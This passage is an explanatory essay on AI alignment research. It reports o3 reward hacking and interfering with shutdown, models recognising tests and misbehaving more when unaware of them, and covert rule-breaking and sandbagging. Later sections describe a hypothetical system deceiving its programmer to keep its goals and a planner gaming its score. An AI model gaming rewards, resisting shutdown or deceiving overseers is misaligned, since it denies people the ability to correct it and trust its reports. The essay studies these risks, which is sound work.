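METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested language models for a related behaviour called reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30 percent of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain part of the difference. When METR described one of these exploits to o3 and asked whether it was what the user wanted, o3 answered no all ten times.

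So o3's failures did not come from misunderstanding the user, but they aren't clear evidence of inner misalignment either. If similar tricks had earned rewards during training, o3 learned what its training objective encouraged, and the objective was at fault. We often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a failure came from inner misalignment or a faulty objective.

A model can also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and others from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

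In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that such awareness affects behaviour. They trained o3 to consider written principles against deception before it acts, then tested it in more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But o3's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, o3 misbehaved more without it. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from o3 getting better at recognising tests, which would be of little use outside them.

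Agents also sometimes exceed the authority people give them. In 2025, Palisade Research, another nonprofit, gave models a series of mathematics problems, warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished, and told them to allow it. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown program anyway. Researchers at Google DeepMind then studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setup and found that it stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The original behaviour may therefore reflect confusion about priorities more than an attempt to survive. Even so, an operator who needs to stop an agent can't count on having written perfect instructions.

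None of these experiments examined any model's internals for a planner with its own objective, which is the danger Hubinger and colleagues define. The results do show that a good test record can have several causes, some of which would not persist outside the test.

### A learner that people wrote

Byrnes expects that people could build a very capable system without a blind search for its learning algorithm. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares this with building an agent that learns to play Pac-Man. Engineers write the code that trains the agent, so they do the job evolution did for the brain, and Byrnes calls this "intelligent design, not evolution". A learning algorithm can be far simpler than what it learns. For example, many programmers can write the code for an image-recognition network, but hardly anyone could read its hundred million weights.

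His proposed architecture follows his view of the human brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the cortex, in this view, as a learning machine that starts out a bit like an untrained network and could learn to drive a car or to use language. The hypothalamus and brainstem steer it with a relatively fixed set of rules from evolution, such as that pain is bad. In an artificial version, programmers would write those rules as a reward function. The system would then work roughly like this:

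1. A learned world model predicts what will happen, and a planner uses it to propose something to do.
2. A learned value function estimates how much reward the plan will bring.
3. The system drops plans with low estimates and pursues those with high ones.
4. The written reward function scores what actually happens, and the learning algorithm corrects the value function.

This is close to the hand-written optimization that Hubinger and colleagues suggested. Programmers know where the planner is, what it maximizes and which line of code produces the rewards, and they know that the system's goals must come from those rewards. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* points out that if MuZero's reward function always returned zero, MuZero would keep acting at random and never develop goals of its own.

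In a discussion with Flint, Byrnes nevertheless wrote that all the problems of AI safety, including inaccessible information, are still very hard for such a system. He gave the example of a system whose every part people understand when they first switch it on. After they have it read a book, it has new concepts and expectations that nobody put in by hand, and the learning algorithm that produced them was itself a kind of search. The designers have to study the system to find out what it has learned, even though they know how it learns.

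The designers also have to write the reward function. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter that Byrnes revised in January 2026, describes a hypothetical team that has agreed on a 700-page book about how an AI should behave. Nobody knows how to turn that book into code that returns a number, so researchers look for things that are easier to score. In one proposal, two copies of a system argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. A program can award a point for winning even when nobody knows the right answer, but a debater rewarded for winning may learn to be persuasive instead of correct.

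Even with a good reward function, the learned value function can be wrong. If the overseers punish every lie they catch, "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" fit the record of punishments equally well. The system can also attribute an outcome to the wrong cause, just as someone who is punched by Tessa but mistakes her for her twin sister Jessa will become nervous around Jessa. And a goal can lose its meaning as the world model improves. For example, a system might aim to do what its owner wants while representing the owner as having a single, consistent set of wishes. If it later learns that people want contradictory things at different times, its designers can't easily predict how it will reinterpret the goal.

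Making the value function more accurate isn't always an improvement. A perfect predictor of reward would correctly assign a very high value to a plan to break into the reward function and set the reward to its maximum, but the designers wouldn't want the system to act on that prediction. Byrnes therefore doesn't expect separate solutions for the written reward and the learned values. He thinks that rewards based only on outward behaviour always lead to badly misaligned systems, and puts more hope in rewards that also depend on what the system is thinking.

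That would require some way to read its thoughts. Byrnes compares the task to judging how well Magnus Carlsen is playing chess from a list of the connections in his brain. One reader objected that the brain's own steering system doesn't understand chess either. It relies on learned predictors that translate complicated thoughts into a few simple signals, such as whether something is likely to hurt, and programmers could train similar predictors for things they care about. The plan is reasonable, but the predictors learn from past cases and have to judge new ideas, so they can fail just as the value function can.

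Researchers would also have to keep inspecting the system as it changed. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so researchers can study the same network that people use. Byrnes's system would go on learning, so an analysis of its goals could be out of date within days. Its owners could keep pausing it for a new analysis, but they might then fall behind a company that didn't.

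### When the usual corrections stop working

Developers routinely deal with badly chosen rewards. Byrnes describes one agent that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever, and another that collected points in a boat race by driving in circles. In such cases developers switch the agent off, change the reward or the environment, and train it again. This works as long as the agent can't anticipate it. An agent that plans well in the real world could treat its programmers' corrections as an obstacle and plan to avoid them.

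Byrnes gives an example of Bostrom's point about long-term goals. A system whose goal is to cure cancer notices its programmer opening her laptop to change its goals. Its value function rates a plan to trick her above a plan to let her make the change, so it would deceive her even if its learning algorithm and planner had no bugs. Byrnes thinks such deception is likely from any capable system whose preferences are mainly about the distant future. People also have other kinds of preferences, such as wanting to keep a promise, and he thinks an AI system could have a similar mixture if someone worked out how to produce it.

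He accepts that language models can arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way, but he doesn't expect this to carry over. He thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which makes them behave somewhat like people but also keeps them from working out things far beyond what people already know. The mathematics that OpenAI's models produced in 2026 makes that last claim harder to defend. It doesn't refute his warning about rewards, because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, and reward hacking is the kind of failure he would expect from that.

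Nobody has built the system Byrnes describes, so there are no test results to compare with o3's. He expects very capable versions in roughly 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be sooner or later. His argument is strongest where it relies on general facts about learning. Any system that learns concepts from experience may learn some that its designers didn't foresee, however clearly they wrote the learning algorithm.

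### A readable planner that cleans too much

A program that involves no learning can still behave wrongly. Consider a planner for a cleaning robot in a room with three pieces of dirt. On each turn the robot can collect one piece, tip out everything it has collected, or stop. The planner lists every possible sequence of actions, adds one point for each piece collected, and chooses the sequence with the most points. If the sequences can be longer than four actions, the robot will tip out dirt so that it can collect it again.

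If the robot collects three pieces of dirt and stops, it gets three points. If it collects three, tips them out and collects them again, it gets six. It will keep doing this for as long as it has time. The program has no bugs and its world model is perfect, so the planner correctly predicts what tipping out the dirt will do.

The fault also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. To beat the honest plan, it has to collect at least four pieces, which takes at least five actions, including one to tip out some dirt.

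| Actions the planner looks ahead | Best score | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Collects all the dirt |
| 4 | 3 | Gains nothing by tipping it out |
| 5 | 4 | Tips it out and collects one piece again |
| 7 | 6 | Tips it out and collects all three again |
| 11 | 9 | Does so twice |

A programmer who tested the robot with a planner that looked three actions ahead would see a clean room every time. On a faster computer, the same code could look further ahead and lead the robot to make a mess.

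Because the scoring rule is readable, anyone can find the fault without running the program, by asking what happens if the same piece counts twice. The fault is also easy to fix. If the robot loses a point for each piece it tips out, the second plan earns 3 − 3 + 3 = 3 points, the same as stopping. A tiny penalty for each action then makes stopping better.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that is trained with rewards for clean floors but learns to value sweeping up dust. When it gets the chance, it scatters the dust and sweeps again. Its developers can't fix this by correcting a line of code, because no line specifies the goal. They can change the training and check the robot's behaviour again, but they can't be sure that they have replaced the goal rather than taught the robot when to hide it.

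The repaired planner still doesn't have the goal its owner intended. It loses points only for dirt that it tips out itself. If it can open the door, it can earn eight points instead of three by letting in a visitor whose muddy boots will bring in five more pieces of dirt. The programmer might instead score only how little dirt is on the floor at the end of the day, but a planner that could lock the door could then score higher by keeping everyone out. Each of these rules is short and completely clear, but to find its fault, a reader has to think of something it leaves out, in this case the door.

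*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a more general version of this argument. Goodhart's law is the observation that people who optimize a measure of what they want tend to improve the measure at the expense of the rest of what they want. A trained system's goal can differ from its developers' intentions because they specified the wrong objective or because the system learned the objective imperfectly from limited data. The dirt planner has only the first problem. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on how hard it optimizes. A limit of four actions would have stopped the planner from exploiting the fault in its objective, but it would also rule out any job that takes five, and nobody could have chosen the right limit without knowing about the fault.

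### Comparing the routes

Hubinger judges proposals for safe AI partly by their competitiveness, which he divides into the cost of building a system and the usefulness of the finished product. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Sparse networks are too expensive to train at the frontier, while a hand-written game player may be cheap to build but useless outside its game.

The table applies these considerations to four routes. The trained network is a frontier language model, and the designed learner is Byrnes's system. Synthesized programs include DreamCoder's solutions and the readable game descriptions that EMPA plans with. Verified outputs come from an opaque model and must pass a proof checker, as in ARIA's gatekeeper.

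| Problem | Trained network | Designed learner | Synthesized programs | Verified outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Remains, because nobody chose what the weights represent | Mostly remains, because people can read the learning algorithm but not what it has learned | Much smaller while programs stay short and general | Remains in the model, but matters less for properties that the proof covers |
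| Inner misalignment | Possible, because different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training | Possible, because the learned values may not match the written reward | Possible if a program infers the wrong goal from examples, but a reader can find the mistake | Possible, and the checker sees only what the model submits |
| Misspecified objective | Remains, because training rewards whatever the score measures | Remains, because nobody can write a complete reward function | Remains, though people can inspect the stated goal | Remains, because a valid proof can establish the wrong property |
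| Wrong world model | Possible and hard to find among the weights | Possible, and the model keeps changing as the system learns | Possible, but people can read the rules and test them | Small for pure mathematics, serious for claims about the physical world |
| Misuse | Remains, because general abilities also serve harmful users | Remains, because whoever writes the reward chooses the goal | Limited mainly by how little most such programs can do | Remains unless the specification rules out the harmful use |
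| Competitive pressure | Developers may cut safety work to keep up with rivals | Developers may run the system before they know how to write a safe reward | Strong outside narrow fields, where general models do more | Better models also find more proofs, but a rival can save money by skipping the check |
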